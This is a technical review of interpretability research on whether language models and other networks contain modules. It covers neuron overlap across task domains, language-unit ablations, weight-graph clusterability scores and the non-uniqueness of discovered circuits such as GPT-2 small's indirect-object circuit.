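Their second control was GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. On the reasoning tasks, it usually preferred the same answer for both versions of a problem. Its neuron sets for language were distinct from the rest, but those for the three reasoning domains were hardly distinct from one another. Han and colleagues infer that the separation depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. But GPT-2 small is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and attribution patching can detect little in a model that barely responds to the difference between two prompts. For these reasons, the comparison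 with prompt similarity is better evidence.

Neither control accounts for the similarity of the answers. All nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, and Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer, where a neuron that promotes numbers in general would score well. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) separated the two explanations in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the models the same kind of calculation in digits and in words, and also asked them to spell out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 without solving it. For each task, they defined the circuit as the 2.5% of connections between heads and MLP blocks that scored highest on a refined version of attribution patching.

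The circuits for calculating in digits and in words overlapped relatively strongly, but those for calculating and for spelling out did not, even though the prompts contained the same expressions. This suggests that which circuit a model uses depends more on the required ability than on the vocabulary, at least for arithmetic in smaller models. However, in Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling-out circuit could also calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that, because they fixed the circuit size at 2.5%, the circuit included connections that spelling out doesn't need.

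### Looking for a language network

The localizer contrast gives more dramatic results. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It repeated the word "fool" when 1% of its units, chosen as language units, were turned off, but still completed the sentence when a random 1% were turned off. Across ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating even the 0.125% of units most selective for language clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect.

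However, this is only half of a double dissociation. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a language model without its language units fails at everything, because it cannot understand any task posed in words. They looked for the other half with one localizer for demanding reasoning, which compared hard and easy arithmetic, and one for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Only three of ten models showed signs of specialized units for reasoning, and only four for theory of mind.

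Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, doubt that the language units are a language network. Some units in transformers have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model's output. A contrast based on differences in activation is likely to pick up these outliers. Zeroing them would ruin the output whether or not they have anything to do with language. The random control does not rule this out, because a random 1% of units will contain few of the outliers.

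A narrower contrast avoids some of these problems. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 rules of English grammar in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each rule, they selected the top 1% of units separately on two halves of the sentences, and the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units. When they instead contrasted two arbitrary groups of grammatical sentences, the selections shared only about 1%, the level expected by chance. Outliers that were selected regardless of the contrast would have produced high overlap there too.

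Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no general grammar units, since no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 rules. But agreement rules, which require one word to match another in number or gender, overlapped more with each other than with other rules. Rules from different types of agreement, such as subject with verb and "this" or "these" with a noun, shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement rules shared only 6% to 8% with other rules. In one Gemma model, agreement rules shared about 10% of their units between English and Russian but only 2% between English and Chinese.

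These units may partly respond to oddness in general, because replacing nouns or verbs with unexpected but grammatical ones activated sets of units that overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. Ablating a rule's own units lowered accuracy on that rule by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop for a rule's own units ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma.

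The theory-of-mind localizer may also work better with more stimuli. AlKhamissi and colleagues had used only ten stories per condition. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 100 generated items per condition for four kinds of social situation, and it does report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units. The researchers wanted to know whether models reuse the same mechanisms for pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind and accuracy on pragmatics correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language tests did, which suggests that the correlation doesn't only reflect some models being better at most things. But two abilities can improve together across models without sharing any units, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call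 the overall case for shared mechanisms suggestive.

### Low overlap and shared function

Counting shared parts can give a different answer from testing what the parts can do. Hanna and colleagues compared formal language tasks, such as agreement and plurals, with functional ones, such as tracking objects or recalling capital cities, in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The median overlap between the circuits of two formal tasks was 0.15, only slightly higher than the 0.11 between those of a formal and a functional task, so by this measure the models have no unified language region.

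They then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept the circuit's connections intact, gave all other connections the activations from an altered prompt, and computed

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

where *m* is the full model's score on the task, *m*<sub>∅</sub> is its score on the altered prompt, and *m<sub>C</sub>* is its score with only the circuit intact. A value of 1 means that the borrowed circuit does the task as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for the two mixed directions. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks ended up together. The separation was clearer still with individual neurons as the units, although overlap between neuron sets was low for nearly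 every pair of tasks.

So the formal tasks do share something, probably a few influential parts that a simple count weights the same as the rest. But a typical circuit for one grammar task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

Kisako and colleagues found a similar split between language and arithmetic. Two of their tasks were designed to be as similar as possible across the two domains: finding which part of an expression to calculate first, and finding the head word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task. However, they warn that low overlap doesn't show that two mechanisms are independent, because a few shared connections might have a large effect on both.

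### Stable blocks and changing neurons

The separation largely disappears when the units are heads and MLP blocks, as in the ablations by Li and Subramani described earlier, mostly because the sets chosen for different tasks overlap. With one of their two scoring methods, the sets for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sets for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues likewise found every MLP block in each of their circuits.

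These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, because arithmetic and social reasoning could both depend on an MLP block while using different neurons within it. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, though language neurons also appeared in early layers.

Large parts of a model can still differ in what they contribute. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports that, in five small models, damaging attention weights caused relatively more fluency problems, while damaging MLP weights caused relatively more vague or off-topic text. But the two patterns of symptoms differed by only 3.7 percentage points.

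Neurons have a different problem, because the important ones vary from one example of a task to the next. For each task, Li and Subramani collected the parts that ranked in the top 10% by importance on at least half of the examples. For heads and blocks, this set covered a median of 78% or 89% of the important parts on a given example, depending on the scoring method, compared with about 4% for neurons. In the one model where they tested features from sparse autoencoders, which are units that a second network learns from the model's activations, coverage was little better than for neurons.

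This may be consistent with the agreement study, in which two halves of the data selected mostly the same units, because an average over 500 sentence pairs can be stable even when the individual pairs differ. Han and colleagues also added up each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples before choosing the top 0.1%, and they do not report how much the important neurons varied between examples. Neurons may be more consistent in larger models than in Li and Subramani's, which had only 2 to 4 billion parameters.

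The choice of scoring method adds further uncertainty. For the same task, Li and Subramani's two methods selected sets with a Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. For heads and blocks, changing the method altered the set more than changing the task did. A broad contrast between domains can hold despite this much disagreement, but a list of "the arithmetic neurons" is probably unreliable.

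### Whether to call these sets modules

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop a modular organization like the brain's. They suggest that separate neurons keep different kinds of computation from interfering and let training improve one ability without overwriting another, but they did not test this explanation. Their evidence for modularity is good, at least outside social reasoning, if "modular" means that the strongest neurons for one kind of task affect similar tasks much more than dissimilar tasks.

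But "module" usually suggests a fixed part that does a whole job whenever the job comes up, and that an engineer could inspect or remove separately. The sets of neurons vary too much to count as modules, and the sets of heads and blocks serve too many tasks. Han and colleagues also did not check whether a domain's top neurons could do its tasks with the rest of the model ablated, so there is no evidence that the sets are self-contained. It is safer to say that different domains use different mixtures of neurons within the same blocks. A monitoring detector built on the neurons most active in a few examples of a behaviour may therefore miss the next example, even if the behaviour as a whole has characteristic neurons.

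## Measuring clusters in the network's connections

The studies of neuron overlap started from a task and looked for its neurons. A researcher can also divide the network into groups using only its weights, then investigate what the groups do. This tests for structural modularity, and it could in principle reveal a part of the network that nobody had thought to look for.

### From weights to a score

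Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, turned trained image classifiers into graphs. Each neuron is a node. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them. A network is clusterable if its neurons divide into groups that keep most of the edge weight inside. The score is the normalized cut, or n-cut:

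$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here *W* is the total weight of the edges that leave group *Xᵢ*, and vol adds up the weights of every edge at each of the group's neurons, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. A network with a low n-cut is clusterable. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, *k*, gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group.

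In a small example, one layer has neurons *a* and *b*, and the next has *c* and *d*. The links *a*–*c* and *b*–*d* have weight 1, and the cross links *a*–*d* and *b*–*c* have weight 0.1. If the groups are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}, the links leaving each group have a total weight of 0.2, and each group's volume is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. The n-cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2, or about 0.18. If all four links had weight 1, the n-cut would be 2/4 + 2/4 = 1.0.

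Finding the best division of a large network is computationally infeasible, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge weights in a matrix *A*, and each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix *D*.
2. Compute the normalized Laplacian, *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*), and find its *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
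3. Use those *k* numbers as each neuron's coordinates, and group nearby neurons with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

In the four-neuron example, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. The second gives *a* and *c* the value 1 and *b* and *d* the value −1, which separates the groups. Its eigenvalue is 0.18, the same as the n-cut. In larger networks the eigenvalue and the n-cut are not usually equal, but small eigenvalues still indicate that a good division exists.

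### Random initialization and shuffled weights

An n-cut means little without a baseline, such as the n-cut of the same network before training. But training and pruning make weights uneven, and a few large weights among many zeros can form clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result. If a trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, its weights are more clustered than their sizes alone would explain.

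In the four-neuron example, the two large and two small weights have six possible arrangements. Two of them give an n-cut of 0.18, and for each of the other four, the best division gives about 1.05. A third of shuffles therefore match the original network's score, so its low n-cut is weak evidence of organization.

An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), gives results for four groups. The networks were multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 90% of their weights pruned. Some were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Before training, such networks had n-cuts of 2.3 to 2.45.

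| Training data | Dropout | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

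For MNIST without dropout, nearly all of the improvement over an untrained network also appears in the shuffled versions, so it comes from the uneven sizes of the weights, and their arrangement adds only 0.04. An n-cut of 2.0 with four groups means that about half of a typical group's edge weight connects it to other groups. The 2020 version calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

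Filan and colleagues extended the tests to convolutional networks, whose units are channels that each apply one filter across an image. Six large networks from the VGG, ResNet and Inception families, trained on ImageNet photographs, were all more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. Inception-V3 also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, but its designers had built it with parallel branches. Medium-sized VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were reliably more clusterable than their shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Without pruning, they were no more clusterable than before training.

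### Whether the clusters have functions

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the network had to add the two digits and give the last digit of the sum, so it could process each half separately. In the other, both halves showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. As predicted, the adding networks' n-cuts were further below those of their shuffled versions, but they were no lower than the naming networks' n-cuts.

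A result in the 2020 version counts against reading clusters as sub-tasks. Ten networks memorized random labels for images of random noise, a task with no natural parts. After pruning, all ten had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, and their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on images of clothing without dropout. Networks that failed to learn the random labels were mostly no more clustered than their shuffles. Clusters therefore seem to accompany learning of any kind, even when it involves no separable skills.

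Measuring clusters can also miss functions that are separate. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks on a logical task with four inputs and four outputs. Two of the outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two only on the last two. The networks learned the task perfectly, but in those with two or three hidden layers, the paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were not reliably weaker than the paths between related ones. Positive and negative paths can cancel, so a network can keep two functions apart without separating their connections. A graph of absolute weights cannot show this cancellation because it leaves out the signs.

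Hod, Filan and colleagues, who also did the clusterability work, tested function more directly in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They disabled the part of each cluster within one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in that layer. An unusually large number of clusters did more damage when disabled than the random groups did, but the typical cluster often did not. On a scale where 1 means the same damage as a random group, clusters based on weights averaged 1.21 in a VGG network trained on ImageNet, 0.93 in a ResNet, and 0.68 in a VGG trained on CIFAR-10.

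Hod and colleagues also checked whether disabling a cluster harmed some image classes much more than others. In every type of network they tested this way, the damage varied less between classes, on average, than when they disabled random groups. This doesn't rule out specialization, because a cluster that detects curves would help the network recognize many classes. They found some support for this kind of specialization by generating images to excite a whole cluster at once. In most of the networks, one image could excite a cluster slightly more strongly than a random group.

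A cluster score is therefore evidence about wiring, and is mainly useful for choosing which groups to test. To show that a cluster performs a function, a researcher still has to ablate the whole cluster and run the same checks as for any other set of components: a comparison with matched random groups, a double dissociation and a test of sufficiency. Hod and colleagues compared clusters with matched random groups, but each of their networks had only one task.

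### Clustering neurons by what they do

Another approach groups neurons by the similarity of their behaviour. The standard score, which the physicists Newman and Girvan developed for networks in general, is called modularity:

$$Q=\sum_{c}\left(w_{cc}-a_c^2\right)$$

Here *w<sub>cc</sub>* is the share of all similarity that lies between members of cluster *c*, and *a<sub>c</sub>* is the share assigned to its members when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two neurons. The squared term is the share expected inside the cluster if similarity were spread at random. If the link weights in the four-neuron example are treated as similarities, *Q* is 0.41 for the unequal links and 0 for the equal ones. Unlike spectral clustering, maximizing *Q* also determines the number of clusters.

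Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, applied this score to 249 small networks trained on MNIST. Dropout raised *Q* more than any other training method they tried, although they had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably so that one could replace another that was switched off. A high score can therefore reflect redundancy without any division of labour. Lange and colleagues suggest this may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in the weight graphs.

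The clusters also depended on the definition of similarity. Some measures compared how neurons respond to inputs, and others compared how neurons affect the output. Measures of the same type mostly grouped the same neurons together, but the groups differed widely between the two types. So neurons that respond to the same inputs may not act together on the output, and the result of ablating them depends on their effects on the output.

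The score also has mathematical weaknesses. Putting all neurons in one cluster always gives a *Q* of 0, so the score cannot identify a layer that really is a single cluster. Patil and colleagues needed a separate test for this case and for the case where every neuron is its own cluster. Lange and colleagues question the random baseline, which comes from the study of random connections and may not suit similarities between neurons.

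In a large network, maximizing *Q* can also merge small clusters that are almost unrelated. Merging clusters *i* and *j* changes *Q* by 2(*w<sub>ij</sub>* − *a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*), where *w<sub>ij</sub>* is half the share of total similarity that lies between them. If each cluster accounts for 0.1% of the total, merging them raises *Q* whenever *w<sub>ij</sub>* exceeds one millionth, a thousandth of either cluster's share.

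### Why a transformer's weight graph is hard to define

In the simple networks above, a neuron has weights only to the neighbouring layers. A transformer's MLP neuron has one list of weights for reading from the residual stream (two in many recent models) and another for writing to it. No stored weight connects a neuron in layer 2 with one in layer 20, but the later neuron can read whatever the earlier one wrote. The dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights is a natural substitute for the missing weight. It measures how strongly the later neuron would respond to the earlier one if nothing in between interfered.

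For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting graph would have 458,752 MLP neurons and about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, more than ten times the model's parameter count. Very few of the dot products would be exactly zero. If the neurons' weights pointed in random directions in the 4,096-dimensional stream, and each list were scaled to length 1, the average absolute dot product would be about 0.012. A neuron has about 444,000 possible partners in other layers, so its chance links would add up to about 5,500. A hundred strong links of 0.5 would add only 50. Real weights are not random, but an n-cut on this graph might still mostly measure noise. Removing weak links would help, but the clusters would then depend on the cutoff.

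Much of one neuron's effect on another also depends on the text, so no fixed set of edges can capture all of it. Layers between the two neurons can cancel or amplify a signal. Each block rescales its input from the residual stream by an amount that varies with the text, and each head's attention weights change from one text to another.

Using the numbers in the residual stream as nodes would not solve the problem, because every component would connect to the same 4,096 nodes. ResNets have a milder version of this problem, since some of their connections skip layers. When a unit feeds several layers, Hod and colleagues count its input to each layer as a separate neuron. This lets them build a graph, but the graph no longer shows that these neurons carry the same signal.

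### What clustering has found in transformers

Studies of transformers have mostly avoided the problem by clustering neurons within a layer or by using activations. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) divided each MLP layer of Mistral-7B into 128 equal clusters of neurons with similar input weights. Neurons in the same cluster read similar information from the stream but have no direct connections to each other. Separately, the study selected neurons that were unusually active on one type of text, such as code or biology. These neurons were more concentrated in a few clusters than they were in a randomly initialized model, especially in early and late layers. The clusters were less informative in the middle layers, where much of the domain-specific processing described earlier takes place.

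Pochinkov and colleagues also found that different texts' neurons overlapped in a similar pattern in the trained and untrained models. An untrained model has no skills, so some of the apparent specialization must come from differences in the texts.

They also tested the selected neurons by removing enough of them to lower next-word accuracy on the target text by about 20%. The damage was often fairly specific. Removing biology neurons lowered accuracy on college biology questions to 75% of its original level and left most other subjects close to normal. But removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, and accuracy on philosophy only to 78%.

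In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for "functionality partitions" in Llama-3-8B and another version of Mistral-7B. For each of seven functions, including coding, mathematics and translation, they scored neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts that needed the function from prompts that did not, and selected the top 5%. Pruning a function's neurons generally hurt that function most. But pruning the knowledge neurons in Llama or the translation neurons in Mistral damaged all seven functions, perhaps because the selection included neurons that are active on most inputs. The term "partition" also overstates the result, since the researchers chose the functions in advance and left sorting the neurons into distinct groups to future work.

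Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, did sort them, across all layers of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their algorithm divides the neurons and a collection of prompts into *K* matched pairs, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of prompts. It maximizes

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_{k}|U_k||S_k|}}_{\text{average activation within modules}}\times\underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_{k}1/(|U_k||S_k|)}}_{\text{balance of module sizes}}$$

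where *Uₖ* and *Sₖ* are the neurons and prompts in module *k*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is the average size of neuron *i*'s activation on prompt *j*, after rescaling so that neurons are comparable. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the module that raises the score most, then does the same with the prompts, and repeats until nothing moves.

The modules carry information about content. In the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 modules, a simple classifier given only each module's average activation sorted prompts into seven categories with 82% accuracy. Ordinary *k*-means clusters gave 79%, so most of this information does not depend on the new algorithm. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of modules from 10 to 20, a programming module split into more specialized modules, such as ones for code analysis and systems programming.

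It is less clear that the modules are "decoupled", as the title says. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules cannot overlap, and the score rewards modules of balanced size. The main text reports no ablations and compares the modules only with those from other clustering methods. Given the results from untrained models, it would be useful to know how well random groups of neurons, or modules found in an untrained model, predict a prompt's category.

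*Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) uses "module" in yet another sense. It sorts the layers of Pythia-1B, a small language model, into two modules by how the geometry of their activations changes during training. This grouping of whole layers doesn't show whether neurons form groups within or across them. None of these studies measures an n-cut for a whole language model, so they leave open whether its wiring is modular in Filan and colleagues' sense.

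### Training networks to be clusterable

If ordinary training doesn't produce clean clusters, developers could train for them. Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian during training. Small eigenvalues are linked to low n-cuts, so the penalty pushes the weights towards an arrangement that divides easily. They tried this on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on images of digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The n-cuts are for 12 groups, averaged over ten networks.

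| Penalty | Pruning | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the trained networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The penalty had mainly made the weights more uneven. With pruning, the penalized networks more often exceeded their shuffled copies in clusterability, and the average share of edge weight leaving a group fell from 59% to 46%. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, which raised the error rate from 6.6% to 10.4%, though Filan and colleagues call the loss small.

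Another method takes less compute because it changes only the initial weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, then trained the network as usual. This made multilayer perceptrons more clusterable with no loss of accuracy, but a milder version increased clusterability much less in convolutional networks.

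Patil and colleagues instead pruned the network repeatedly. They removed neurons and then connections, retrained after each round, and kept only the cuts that left validation accuracy as high as the full network's. This takes a lot of computation because each round repeats the full training. On their logical tasks, the surviving connections matched the known structure, including sub-functions that several outputs share. But those tasks are tiny, and the researchers could check the result against a structure they already knew, which isn't possible for a language model.

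## Circuits, and whether a task has only one

Unlike clustering, which divides up a network without reference to any task, circuit discovery starts from one task and looks for a small set of components and connections that can perform it while the rest of the model is ablated. The same model can yield very different circuits for the same task, yet researchers often present the one they find as *the* circuit. This is a strong localization claim because it implies there is only one place to inspect.

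### A graph of components

Circuit discovery treats the model as a computation graph whose nodes are the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. Every component adds to the residual stream, so each later component receives the sum of everything before it. The graph has one edge for each term in that sum. Cutting the edge from head A to head B removes or replaces A's contribution to B's input, while all other later components still receive A's output.

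GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks but about 32,500 edges, partly because the standard graph counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model is given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit (the score before conversion to a probability) than the other name on 99.3% of these prompts. The average difference across all the prompts is 3.56.

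They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent directly to the output with what it sent on a similar prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference changed. They then looked for the heads that fed the important ones, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads (three classes) | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
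| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

With the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But it contains 18% of the model's heads, and all the MLP blocks were still running. Ablating every MLP block after the first left the model unable to do the task.

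The account of the heads' roles also predicted a new mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%, whereas it was 0.4% with an extra mention of John instead. Someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result is useful because it comes from the model with nothing ablated.

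The backup heads came as a surprise. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over (a case of self-repair). A circuit can therefore be faithful and still leave out parts that can do the same job. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and needs only one of them to get the answer. *C*₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is half the story. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Removing the same heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the model *M* should leave them performing similarly:

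$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small for every } K\subseteq C$$

Here *F* is the average logit difference. In the example, setting *K* = *C*₁ leaves the circuit empty, while the model can still do the task through *C*₂. The 26-head circuit passed when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search found sets for which the gap was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference, so even this unusually careful account is incomplete.

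### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it in three main ways.

Iterative removal, as in the method ACDC, works through the edges from the output back to the input. It gives each edge *e* the activation from an altered prompt and deletes the edge if the output hardly changes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,p_{C\setminus\{e\}}\big)<\tau$$

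Here *C* is the set of edges still in place, and the *p* terms are the next-token probabilities of the full model and of the model without *e*. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller but less faithful circuit.

Gradient attribution scores edges using the attribution patching described earlier and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It is fast, but it scores each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect.

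Learned masks give every edge an adjustable switch and leave the model's weights unchanged. Gradient descent trains the switches to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible, and a final step rounds each switch to on or off. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that this method exactly recovered the known circuits of two transformers compiled from simple programs, and that it found more faithful circuits in GPT-2 small than earlier methods did.

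Faithfulness is usually measured with the normalized score introduced earlier, where 1 matches the intact model. The score depends on which parts of the model the researcher leaves running. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had a selected one. Keeping all the outgoing edges raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

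### Two edge sets for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits on purpose. They trained a mask on GPT-2 small, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the same edges:

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here *R* is the set of edges already found, *E* is the set of all edges, σ(*lₑ*) is how far edge *e* is switched on, and λₒ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the training objective favours small sets of edges that do the task and whose removal makes the model fail at it. Unselected edges carried zero, so each set had to do the task without them.

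For IOI, one set of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289 both reached 100% accuracy. The two sets shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either set. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of sets overlapped by 5% to 11% and mostly scored above 95%. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 runs on IOI.

This is good evidence that a faithful edge set need not be unique, but several details make the result less dramatic. The two IOI sets shared 64.2% of their nodes, and each used around 70% of the graph's nodes. They mostly connect the same components in different ways, and neither is localized to a few. Without the overlap penalty, two runs shared 18.5% of their edges.

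The accuracy measure is also lenient, because it only requires "Mary" to score higher than "John". When Chen and colleagues trained another mask-learning method to reproduce the model's full next-token distribution, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34%. With a loss based only on the task, the figure was 6.4%. They suggest that the stricter goal makes results look stable by forcing the mask to keep edges unrelated to the task. That may be right, but the gap also means that how much a task's circuits differ depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to explain.

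The 11 edges found in every run form a core of sorts, and on their own they solved over 90% of IOI prompts. Chen and colleagues then reduced this core to three edges that still scored 86.7%. These three form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which normally push against the right answer. It probably succeeds here because nothing reaches its query and key inputs, which makes it spread its attention evenly. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so even attention would lower John's score more. This solves the task, but the intact head doesn't behave this way.

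Chen and colleagues argue that no edge in this core is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. If the edges only formed a chain, removing one would break it and removing a second should change little, so they must also matter through other paths. They also found working sets without any of the three edges, but only after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. That split makes the task much easier, because if the right answer always comes first, a circuit can succeed by copying the first name without checking which one is repeated.

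### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem on why alternative circuits should exist. It makes three main assumptions:

1. Removing an edge removes one term from a sum, with no normalization layers to rescale the rest.
2. The model's preferred answer leads by a margin of at least γ, and pruning changes no logit by as much as γ/2.
3. The edges' effects on the logits approximately add up, with little interaction between them.

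The theorem also assumes that two edge sets with low overlap have nearly the same total effect on the logits. It follows that both sets give the model's usual answers. The argument is valid, but its premises already assume most of the conclusion.

The proof uses a counting argument for the existence of such pairs. If every logit is rounded to a grid, and there are more edge sets than possible combinations of rounded logits, at least two edge sets must produce the same combination. But this only shows that the two sets agree with each other. They could both be wrong, so the proof relies on the second assumption for their agreement with the full model.

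The counting argument also covers only a small number of prompts. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ edge sets. Even if each logit had only two possible rounded values, 78 prompts with two logits each would have 2¹⁵⁶ possible combinations, more than the number of edge sets. The finer graph used in the experiments has far more edge sets, so the argument would cover more prompts. Still, the theorem is best read as an explanation of how non-uniqueness could arise, with the experiments as the evidence that it does.

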